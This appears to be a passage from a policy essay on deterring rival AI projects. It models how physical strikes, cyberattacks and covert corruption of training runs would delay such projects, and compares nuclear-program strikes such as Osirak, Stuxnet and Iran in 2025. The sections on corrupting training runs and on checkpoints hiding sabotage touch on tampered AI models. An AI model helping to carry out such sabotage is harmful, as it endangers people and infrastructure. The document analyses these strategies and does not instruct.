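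Running ordinary services at several sites is fairly easy because each site can answer different users. Training one model across them is harder because the chips have to keep combining their results. Chips in one building can do this over very fast connections, but chips in different cities have to send the data through long cables and may sit idle while they wait.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each exchange between two sites involves 2 terabytes of data. A connection carrying 1 terabit a second would take 16 seconds to complete an exchange. If the chips calculate for 20 seconds and then wait for the exchange, each step takes 36 seconds and training runs 44% slower. If the sites exchange results only once every 100 steps, they lose less than 1% of their time. But the sites change separate copies of the model between exchanges, and combining copies that have diverged can make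 each training step less useful. The developer can reduce that problem by paying for faster connections or compressing the data.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without big data centers, partly because of progress in distributed training. An attacker would then have no obvious building to threaten.

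Spreading a project across several sites doesn't provide much protection if the attacker knows where all of them are and can hit them at once. Suppose a project has ten equal sites and can continue as long as five survive. If each strike has a 90% chance of destroying its target, and the strikes succeed or fail independently, an attack on all ten would stop the project more than 99% of the time. If the attacker has found only seven, the chance drops to 85%. If it has found only five, it can't stop the project. Dispersal therefore works much better with concealment, which is difficult for buildings that use as much electricity as a city.

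Even if the sites aren't concealed, dispersal may deter an attack by requiring a larger one. A strike on one remote data center might kill few people and end quickly, but simultaneous strikes on ten would look more like the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues put attacks on many data centers at the top of their escalation ladder. Dispersal also creates new targets, because the sites depend on the cables between them. The project would need spare connections and would lose some of the savings of building one large site.

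### Security, spare capacity, backups and air defenses

An air gap, a complete separation between a computer system and outside networks, makes remote sabotage harder. It is inconvenient for a company that wants staff in several cities to work on a model and millions of customers to use it. A developer could isolate the training system and move finished models to other computers, but it would still have to trust the employees, equipment and software updates that entered the isolated site. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges even though the plant was not connected to the internet.

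Better security can also slow research, and Hendrycks and colleagues list balancing security and productivity as a problem with no neat technical solution. If extra checks lengthened a two-year project by 10%, they would add more than two months, a large part of a six-month lead. A company in a close race might prefer to risk sabotage, though one ahead of its rivals might accept the delay.

AI could make projects easier to protect. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a well-funded project might use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software, and that better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder. It also warns that attackers will improve, and that no one yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. It notes that states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, even while at war. If cyberattacks on a prepared target are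 already hard, MAIM's covert options may be weaker than its supporters expect.

The cost of spare capacity is easier to predict. A state that wants to keep 5 gigawatts running after losing a 1-gigawatt site needs six such sites. At the Emirati rate, the sixth site would add about $30 billion, a fifth of the cost of the other five. It could serve ordinary customers until the state needed it for training. After an attack, the owner would have to interrupt those services, and a government might have to take over private computers to pool the surviving capacity.

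Storing checkpoints off-site is probably the cheapest protection. A connection of 100 gigabits a second can copy a 10-terabyte checkpoint to another city in less than 15 minutes. Quiet corruption takes more care to guard against because a damaged model may be copied to the new sites before anyone notices. Developers can keep older versions, but each storage site is another place where a spy might steal the weights.

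The attacks in the Gulf showed how much backups matter. In October 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reported that Amazon had concluded in September that it could not restore access to data stored only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had recovered by using backups or copying data that they could still reach. Water from the fire suppression systems caused some of the original damage, so an attack can damage equipment that the weapon doesn't hit.

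Active defense means stopping a weapon before it arrives. Its value depends mainly on who is attacking. The Emirates want to intercept or jam drones and missiles from Iran, a much weaker military power than the United States or China. If a defense system has a 90% chance of stopping each missile, a data center has a 59% chance of escaping unharmed from an attack with five missiles, but only a 12% chance with twenty. Interceptors may therefore stop a small attack or force the attacker to plan a much larger one, but they can't make a large building safe from a superpower that is willing to keep firing.

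### What protection does to each threat

Most forms of hardening weaken some kinds of sabotage and leave others almost untouched. None of them prevents a rival from cutting off trade.

| Measure | Effect on quiet sabotage | Effect on missile strikes | How visible the work is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | Little | Strong, if power and cooling also survive | Visible for years |
| Dispersal | Little, with more sites to guard | Requires a larger attack | Usually visible |
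| Air gaps and tighter security | Can be strong | None | Mostly hidden |
| Spare capacity | Limited | Speeds recovery | Usually visible |
| Off-site checkpoints | Saves earlier work | Saves the model but not the chips | Almost entirely hidden |
| Air defenses | None | Better against small attacks | Usually visible |

A state that wants to defeat denial altogether has to combine several measures. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a defense may have little value if it leaves some weaknesses exposed, because the attacker will go for those. He recommends having a team play the attacker, since the most dangerous weaknesses may not be the most obvious. Companies may refuse to pay for changes that make their work less efficient, especially if the government can't convince them that an attack is likely.

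Hardening an AI project affects deterrence by punishment only where it also protects targets a rival would threaten outside the project. Air defenses around a data center might also cover a nearby power plant, for example. Mazarr's broader program of resilience goes further because a society with a stronger power grid and good disaster recovery would suffer less from attacks on infrastructure, though it would still lose export income under sanctions. As hardening makes denial less reliable, a deterring state has more reason to rely on punishment.

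Stronger cybersecurity alone could leave governments with only the more violent threats. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A government might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there, risking nuclear war.

Suppose, for example, that stopping a project would spare the deterring state 200 units of harm. A cyberattack has an 80% chance of working and an expected harm from escalation of 20, so its expected net benefit is 140. A missile strike has a 90% chance of working but an expected harm from escalation of 100, so its net benefit is only 80, and the state chooses the cyberattack. If better security reduces the cyberattack's chance of working to 20%, its net benefit falls to 20 and the state chooses the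 missile strike instead.

The result depends on how much the state fears a wider war. If the expected harm from escalation after a missile strike were 200, the strike would do the state more harm than good. Its only remaining option would be a cyberattack that would probably fail, so the project would be fairly safe. Mazarr considers attacks on a superpower's AI industry so impractical and risky that leaders will probably reject them. If he is right, strong cybersecurity could remove most of the danger without tunnels. But the same security could push a government toward missiles if it believes its survival is at stake.

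### Attacking before the protection is finished

If a project will soon be safe from attack, its rival has a reason to attack now. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union. They expect that some leaders facing an AI monopoly would likewise consider acting while they still could. Hardening a project can end a rival's chance to attack even if the AI is still years from being dangerous.

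Without hardening, the rival benefits from waiting because it may learn that the project is harmless. Suppose it sees a 40% chance that the project will become dangerous and cause it a harm of 500. An attack has an 80% chance of working, and the expected harm from escalation is 100. Attacking immediately prevents an expected harm of 160 (40% of 80% of 500), so its net value is 60. If the rival waits and attacks only if the danger proves real, it has a 40% chance of making an attack worth 300 (80% of 500, minus 100). Waiting is therefore worth 120 on average, so the rival waits.

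Now suppose that by the time the rival learns whether the project is dangerous, hardening will have cut the chance of a successful attack to 10%. A later attack would then prevent only 50 of the harm on average, half the harm it would cause through escalation. The rival would never carry it out, so waiting is worth nothing, while an immediate attack is worth 60. By hardening its project, the racing state has given its rival a reason to attack immediately, even though the project will most likely turn out to be harmless.

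This makes slow, visible hardening particularly dangerous. If burial takes several additional years, the rival will have plenty of time to spot the work by satellite. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the rival could sabotage the site during construction. An unfinished data center is already a plausible target in war. In October 2026 Ukraine struck one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But Ukraine was already at war, and it was attacking Russian data centers in retaliation for Russian attacks on its own. Attacking a construction site in peacetime would be a much bigger step, and the racing state could still continue training above ground.

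Measures that are quick or hard to see, such as better security and off-site checkpoints, give a rival less time to react. But a rival that doesn't know about the protection may attack anyway, expecting to succeed, and the protection then only limits the damage. To deter the attack as well, a government could announce its new defenses once they were working and show enough of them to be believed, without revealing how to defeat them.

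Hardening early is safer than hardening late. In the example, an immediate attack is worthwhile only if the rival sees more than a 25% chance that the project will become dangerous. If it puts the chance at 10%, it will let the hardening go ahead, even though it will lose the ability to attack later. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which no moment of severe disadvantage is approaching. If this is right, the United States could harden its projects now at less risk than during an intelligence recursion. But a large underground site started today might still be unfinished when Chinese leaders changed their minds.

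## How long attacks on computing capacity would delay a project

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project needs to know how much time it would gain. The debate over MAIM began with little more than guesses about this. In July 2026 a researcher whom Delaney had mentored published a model of how physical strikes on compute would affect American and Chinese progress toward superintelligence. In the model, extensive attacks delayed the target by roughly one to five years, but by no more than three if they came in the last year before superintelligence.

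The paper that presents the model concludes that a state determined to keep racing would eventually succeed, so strikes could not maintain a stalemate for decades. But a racing state with a lead of only a few months would lose its monopoly if strikes delayed it by even a year. The attacker would also have to keep its own compute, which is doubtful because the victim could retaliate against it.

### From chips to progress

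The strike model measures progress in effective compute, a unit in which better algorithms count as extra chips. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the arithmetic, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

The model sets the amount of effective compute a state would need to reach a milestone, such as an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. It forecasts how much compute each country will have by combining a projection of worldwide growth with data on existing clusters. It takes the pace of software progress from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI might advance. The model then removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the state reaches the milestone.

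A project that loses chips has less compute for training. It also discovers better algorithms more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research themselves.

In the model, China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute. This figure relies on two estimates from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Nick Corvino estimated that China's AI industry would need computing equivalent to 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Aqib Zakaria counted shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented foreign computing, and reached a total of 2.7 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025.

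The model lowers China's share to 9% by the time of an attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access. Some of the compute in the ChinaTalk estimates is in foreign data centers, so strikes on Chinese territory couldn't destroy it.

### Existing chips and future chips

Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute barely changed the date of superintelligence in the model, because compute grows so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose that a racing state has 100 units of compute and would triple its stock every year without an attack. If an attack destroys 90 units but the state keeps installing new chips on schedule, it is back to 100 units after seven months. It has 210 units after one year instead of 300, and 810 after two years instead of 900.

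At most about ten plants worldwide make the most advanced chips or package them with their memory. Destroying these plants would probably eliminate more than 90% of new compute for years, even if suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment escaped damage. The longest delay from this kind of attack was nearly ten times the longest delay from striking data centers alone.

But an attack on chip production has to come early, because once the racing state has installed most of the chips it needs, it can finish the project without new ones. In the model, these attacks lose most of their value at about the time that powerful AI systems give rivals clear evidence of danger. A government would therefore have to attack chip plants while the case for it was still speculative. China would also hurt itself by attacking Taiwan's plants, since its own developers use smuggled chips made there.

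Striking data centers and chip plants together added little to the longest delay, but the attack remained effective for longer. A racing state that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones, and the attack on production takes those away. The most extreme case adds a sustained campaign that destroys 90% of new compute every month. Delays were much longer in this case because most chips are never made and most of the rest are destroyed once they are installed.

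The table extends the simple calculation to these attacks. It ignores better algorithms and assumes that the chip plants stay out of action throughout.

| Attack | Delay if the project needs only today's compute | Delay if it needs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of existing compute | 4 months | Less than 1 month |
| 90% of existing compute | 7 months | 1 month |
| 90% of future chip production | None | 24 months |
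| 90% of both | 25 months | 25 months |
| 90% of both, and 90% of new chips as they arrive | 49 months | 50 months |

Better algorithms would shorten these delays. At the rate Scher and colleagues cited, they triple each chip's effective compute every year. If the attack didn't slow that progress, a project that needed only today's effective compute would lose 13 months instead of 25 from the combined attack, and 20 months instead of 49 from the sustained campaign. The attack would slow it, so the actual delay would fall between each pair of figures.

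The combined attack leaves the racing state with a tenth of the compute it would have had. In the simple calculation, this delays it by 13 to 25 months. That is close to an independent rule of thumb from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which estimates that having ten times as much compute as a rival gives a lead of one to two years.

### Pooling the compute that survives

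The racing state can respond by giving its leading developer other companies' chips. In the strike model, the government gives the developer 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any built later. The developer uses all of it for AI research and stops serving customers, which had taken up 37% of its compute. These changes nearly cancel the effect of striking both data centers and chip plants.

Plenty of compute is available to pool. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) probably had less than half between them. The rest ran smaller companies' models, recommended posts on social media and did other work that a government could interrupt in an emergency.

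Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading developer uses 15 of them, 10 for research and 5 for customers. An attack destroys 80 units across the country. If the developer then gets 90% of the remaining 20 for research, it has 18, almost twice as much as before. The attack would have to destroy about 89% of the country's compute to leave the developer with less for research than it had before.

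A blockade that stops new chips without destroying any could speed the project up. All 100 units survive, so pooling gives the developer 90 for research. It would otherwise have needed two years to reach that level, with its compute tripling each year. The strike model's author warns that China could make this mistake by blockading Taiwan, if the blockade frightened the American government into pooling compute that it would otherwise have left in private hands. A long enough blockade would still slow the project later.

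Pooling chips would be harder in practice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that H100 equivalents compare chips by the number of operations they can theoretically perform. The measure doesn't show whether the chips can work together. Google's chips need different software from Nvidia's, and chips in distant cities can't easily train one model. Pooled chips could still run separate experiments or copies of an AI that does research, so a government would probably gain more research capacity than training capacity.

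How much a government would gain by seizing other companies' compute also depends on how much the leading developers already use. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples, would have about 80% within five years. Seizing the rest would then add little. China's compute may become this concentrated sooner, since CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the Americans. A project that already uses most of the available compute would have less to draw on after an attack.

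### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

The strike model's estimate of several dozen targets, including chip plants, is meant to be conservative. Each site may contain several buildings that an attacker would have to disable separately.

Data on the largest sites support an estimate of this size. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's largest campus held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, and xAI's two main data centers together held about 550,000. Each amount was about 3% of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents then operating worldwide. An attacker would have to destroy almost 30 campuses the size of Anthropic's to eliminate 90% of that capacity, and most sites are smaller.

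Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. This concentration makes it easier for the government to pool compute, because it would need to deal with only a few owners, but it doesn't help an attacker much if those owners have data centers in many places.

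Data centers that stand close together may be easier for an attacker to reach, but the attacker still has to disable each of them. According to Defense.info, the weakness exposed by the strikes in the Gulf is more concentrated in the United States, a few miles from the Pentagon.

The model's author considers an American attack on this scale very difficult and a Chinese one almost infeasible. China would have to hit many more targets with armed forces less able to operate far from home. It would probably lose its own data centers to retaliation and end up further behind than before. Russia and other states with little AI compute would have less to lose, but few of them could carry out such an attack.

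### Whether the racing state would keep building

In the model, the racing state is assumed to spend whatever it takes to keep building on schedule. Its author accepts that investors and insurers would be reluctant to back data centers that an enemy was likely to destroy, and suggests the government might pay instead. That would be a huge commitment. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of American national income.

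Attacks could discourage investors without destroying much. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. Voters might also object to paying for replacements. Even without any threat of war, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill in Congress to suspend construction of AI data centers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*. An attack might weaken such opposition by making AI look like a matter of national survival, or strengthen it by making it dangerous to live near a data center.

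Money can't remove every bottleneck. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that small shortages of copper or of the steel used in transformers can hold up a data center for years. Growth may slow even in peacetime. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds a year to the time needed to build more. If a country's compute would only double each year, a strike on 90% of its stock would set it back 11 months instead of seven, and the combined attack would delay it by about 40 months instead of 25. So if the model's growth forecast is too high, its estimated delays are probably too short.

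The baseline could also be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that forecasts of AI progress rarely allow for a war over Taiwan, which would disrupt chip production whether or not China was thinking about superintelligence. Such a war would cause much of the delay without any strikes on data centers, and later strikes would cause longer delays because replacement chips would be scarce.

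The model covers only the destruction of compute and leaves out attacks on the project's electricity supply, staff and research records. A broader attack would presumably cause a longer delay, but would look even more like general war.

### How much research depends on compute

The assumption about software progress matters more than any other, because missiles can't destroy a published algorithm. In the strike model's example, an AI that could match an expert virologist might need 10 billion times as much effective compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Hardware will probably provide no more than a thousandfold increase by 2030, so algorithms would have to provide the remaining factor of 10 million.

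Algorithms might improve very quickly once AI systems do all the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year. At a steady rate, that is a tenfold increase every two months, so losing 90% of compute would set the project back by only two months if research continued at the same speed.

An attack that destroyed part of a project's computing capacity would slow the project, but nobody knows by how much. Losing 90% of its compute would cut the pace of research to 32% of what it was if that pace is proportional to the square root of compute, or to 56% if it is proportional to the fourth root.

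The difference is large in a short race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. If an attack destroyed 90% of a developer's compute halfway through and the developer couldn't replace any of it, the remaining nine months of work would take 28 months in the first case and 16 in the second, a delay of 19 or seven months. Either delay would matter if a rival were only a few months behind, but a state that needed several years to develop its own superintelligence would gain little from a seven-month delay.

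For a government that fears loss of control, a delay can also add to the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* separates the danger of using an AI model, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much more capable it is. Delay prolongs the danger from use, but it reduces the danger from training only if people learn to make AI safer in the meantime. In the paper's model, a developer at full speed devotes 5% of its compute to safety. A developer that has just lost most of its chips to a foreign attack might devote even less, and its government would probably move the work to protected sites under military control. The strike model's author therefore doubts that time gained by force would do much to make AI safer.

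### Corrupting a training run

Covert sabotage avoids many of the problems of physical strikes, but it usually causes a shorter delay. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and an intruder begins to corrupt it on day 20. If the engineers notice on day 50, they can return to the checkpoint from day 20 and lose 30 days, plus repair time. If they notice only when they test the finished model, they lose 70 days. Corrupting one run can rarely delay a project by much more than the run's length.

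If sabotage forces a developer to repeat a training run but leaves its chips undamaged, the developer will have more compute for the second attempt, because new chips keep arriving. If its compute triples every year, a run repeated three months later can use about 30% more. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes a similar point about voluntary pauses, after which a developer reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

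A saboteur could try again, but each attack makes the next one harder. The strike model paper describes cyberattacks on important infrastructure as mostly "one-shot weapons", because using a software flaw reveals it to the victim, who then fixes it. After a few serious incidents, companies might also air-gap their training systems and screen their staff properly. Suppose that a successful attack delays the project by two months, that the first attack has an 80% chance of working, and that each later one is half as likely to work as the one before. Even an unlimited number of attacks would then cause a total delay of about three months on average.

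MIRI notes that a deterring state may have to try milder measures to find out whether it needs harsher ones. This is difficult with covert sabotage, because trying it uses up the access it depends on. A state that saves its best access for an emergency won't know beforehand how well the sabotage works.

Quiet interference with equipment might last longer than an open attack. If a saboteur slowed a project by 20% for a year without anyone noticing, the project would end the year more than two months behind. That delay would not stop a state with a comfortable lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI program.

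### Whether developers could trust a repaired model

Sabotage could do more lasting damage by making the racing state distrust its own AI. A developer that finds one corrupted run has to consider whether the intruder also tampered with earlier checkpoints, the training data or the tools used to test the model. It may have many places to check. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined the security of data centers, suppliers, software, energy and staff.

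Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a checkpoint contains hidden sabotage, and their tests would catch such sabotage 80% of the time. If the checkpoint passes, the chance that it is sabotaged falls to about 5%. A company might accept that risk for a customer service program, but a government might prefer to start again from an older copy if the system designs weapons or trains its own successors. Starting again could delay the project far longer than the original attack did.

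A believable claim of sabotage could force the same checks even if nothing had been corrupted, though a government that had found nothing after several such claims would begin to ignore them. A developer a few weeks ahead of its rival might also use the doubtful model anyway to keep its lead.

Corrupting a rival's training run has a serious drawback for a deterring state that fears loss of control. The resulting model could behave unpredictably, and if the rival uses it despite the damage, the sabotage will have increased the danger it was meant to prevent. Such a state would do better to interrupt training openly than to alter what the model learns.

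### AI tools for attackers and defenders

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. The Center for AI Safety describes a 2025 experiment in which language models broke into real systems better than many human professionals did. Anthropic's Claude Mythos later found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A state with such a model can run many copies at once, so it may be able to find new flaws to replace the ones it has used. Cyberattacks would then be easier to repeat, and the average delay from a campaign could be much longer than three months.

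Defenders can use the same tools, and a developer with the best model has a head start if it limits who else can use that model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. But after finding a flaw, the developer may have to wait for a supplier to write a patch and then install it without interrupting a training run, while an attacker needs to find only one unpatched flaw.

In cyberattack and defense, the advantage probably goes to the side with better models and more compute to run them on. MAIM depends on the weaker side being able to attack successfully, because the state with the most reason to sabotage a rival is usually the one that has fallen behind. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, according to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, so it could run many more copies of its models to search its own systems for flaws than China could run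 to attack them. As the gap in AI ability grows, the weaker state's cyberattacks may stop working.

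## What attacks and sanctions did to nuclear programs

There are no public reports of a government attacking a rival's AI project to stop it. The closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons programs, which other governments have bombed, hacked and sanctioned for decades. Most of the evidence on attacks concerns programs already under way, because it is hard to identify programs that governments never started for fear of being bombed.

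| Program | What the attackers hit | Effect on the timetable | What the program did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | A reactor that was not yet running | Disputed, from no real delay to 15 years | Grew, went secret and switched to enriching uranium |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor close to completion | No known replacement | Apparently ended |
| Iran, about 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed, from almost none to two years | Recovered and expanded |
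| Iran, since June 2025 | The known enrichment plants | Three to nine months more to build a bomb | Left the damaged plants idle and kept digging elsewhere |

### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied research reactor at Osirak in Iraq. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that it caused no substantial delay.

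Reiter thinks the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. Iraqi scientists expected it to make about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, while the CIA estimated 1, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so by these estimates Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians at the site and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Each bomb would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

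After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back an imprisoned physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's account, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that the reactor was gone while the new program proceeded in secret.

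Jeremy Tamsett, who in Reiter's view makes the best-argued defense of the raid, points out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Without the reactor, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved very difficult. Reiter replies that Iraq had one working centrifuge by August 1990 and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994. Reiter adds that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several problems in designing the bomb itself, so they probably would not have had one by 1991 with either plutonium or enriched uranium.

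*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and reached a conclusion between these two. It found that the raid started a covert weapons program where none had existed, but forced it onto a slower technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb a decade later. An Arms Control Association article describes Iraq's nuclear effort before the raid as lacking consistent political direction. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* connects the case to what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

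Braut-Hegghammer's account is the most convincing because it explains both why the program grew and why it was slow. How much of the growth the raid caused is less certain. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which gave Hussein another reason to want a bomb. Some of the testimony is also doubtful, since former colleagues and inspectors have accused Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist Reiter draws on, of exaggerating his role. But Hussein's conversation with Jafar is fairly direct evidence that the raid strengthened his commitment. In the earlier model, that would mean the attack delayed the project but also raised V, the value its owner placed on finishing it.

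### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials said it contained a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped build. Syria denied this and cleared away the wreckage. No evidence of a replacement has emerged, though in 2025 the IAEA was still trying to settle questions about Syria's past nuclear work.

Syria was an unusually easy target. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, note that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had each concentrated their facilities in one place. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), suggests that a country at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding a supplier. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has a greater stake in doing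 so. Syria depended on foreign help and had little capacity to rebuild without it. A civil war also began there in 2011, so the raid is not the only reason Syria has no bomb today.

The Syrian case is less encouraging for deterrence. Syria built its reactor even though Israel had already bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. That attack seems to have led Syria to hide the project.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 machines in late 2009 and early 2010, which is consistent with MIRI's figure of 11%. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration believed the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that Stuxnet had done little, since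 Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing.

If 11% of the centrifuges had stood idle for a whole year, and all were equally productive, Iran would have lost about six weeks of output. A two-year delay would therefore require a larger indirect effect, such as engineers slowing the plant's expansion while they searched for a fault they couldn't explain. That may have happened, but by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the attack. Stuxnet damaged a guarded site without starting a war, but it interrupted the program only briefly and did not persuade Iran to give it up.

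### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one that Iran had only just declared. The plants they hit included Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain.

Before the attack, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months if it chose to. Afterward they estimated nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* (2026), so the attack had added three to nine months. A second war began in February 2026, and the estimate had not changed after two months of war. American forces concentrated on conventional military targets in that war, although Israel hit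 several nuclear sites.

These estimates measure time from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so they don't show how long the program has been stalled. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025 (Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). By then those plants had been out of use for 16 months, much longer than the delay in the intelligence estimates. Iran may have left them alone because it expected to be bombed again, in which case the strikes also had some deterrent effect, or it may be working somewhere inspectors can't see.

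The attacks made it harder for inspectors to keep track of Iran's nuclear program. Iran declared the remaining enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. By November 2026, Reuters reports, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors also can't account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They believe about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan.

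The uranium is the stored product of years of centrifuge work, and it apparently survived the loss of the centrifuges, much as an AI model's weights could survive the loss of its chips. Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright told Reuters that this had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He thinks attacks can destroy practical know-how even though they can't destroy knowledge.

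Iran has kept building underground. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site near Natanz. According to Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026), experts believe the site could withstand powerful bunker-busting bombs, though the United States is developing ways to strike it. Another buried site, near Behjatabad, may be unrelated to the nuclear program. An analyst quoted by Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, thinks it could be a missile base.

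In 2007 Raas and Long argued in *Osirak Redux* that precision weapons could reliably destroy deeply buried targets, and that the main obstacle was therefore finding them. The damage at Fordow supports this, but Pickaxe Mountain suggests that a determined state can still dig deep enough to make an attack much harder. Satellite images have shown the construction there throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to sabotage a buried data center before it is finished, yet Iran dug fastest in a year when it was at war with the United States.

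### What the statistics add

Kreps and Fuhrmann also studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks did less, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important facilities were. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies left much of Iraq's program intact because they hadn't found it. The successful attacks came long before the target country was close to having a weapon, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. Attacks on chip plants have the same problem in the strike model of AI projects.

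In a separate study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps looked at why states attack nuclear programs. They included cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not explain who attacked. States were more likely to attack when they thought their rival might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. This supports the assumption behind MAIM that a frightened government will accept large risks. But Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks usually required a history of violent conflict between the two countries. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War.

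These findings come from a few attacks on a handful of countries, so they are a rough guide at best. Fuhrmann and Kreps applied them to Iran in 2012 and expected bombing to work poorly because the program was dispersed, might include secret sites and didn't depend on foreign suppliers. They also thought Iran could rebuild fairly quickly. Their warning about secret sites looks sound, but Iran has left the damaged plants unrepaired for longer than their forecast suggested.

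### Sanctions and the loss of an ally

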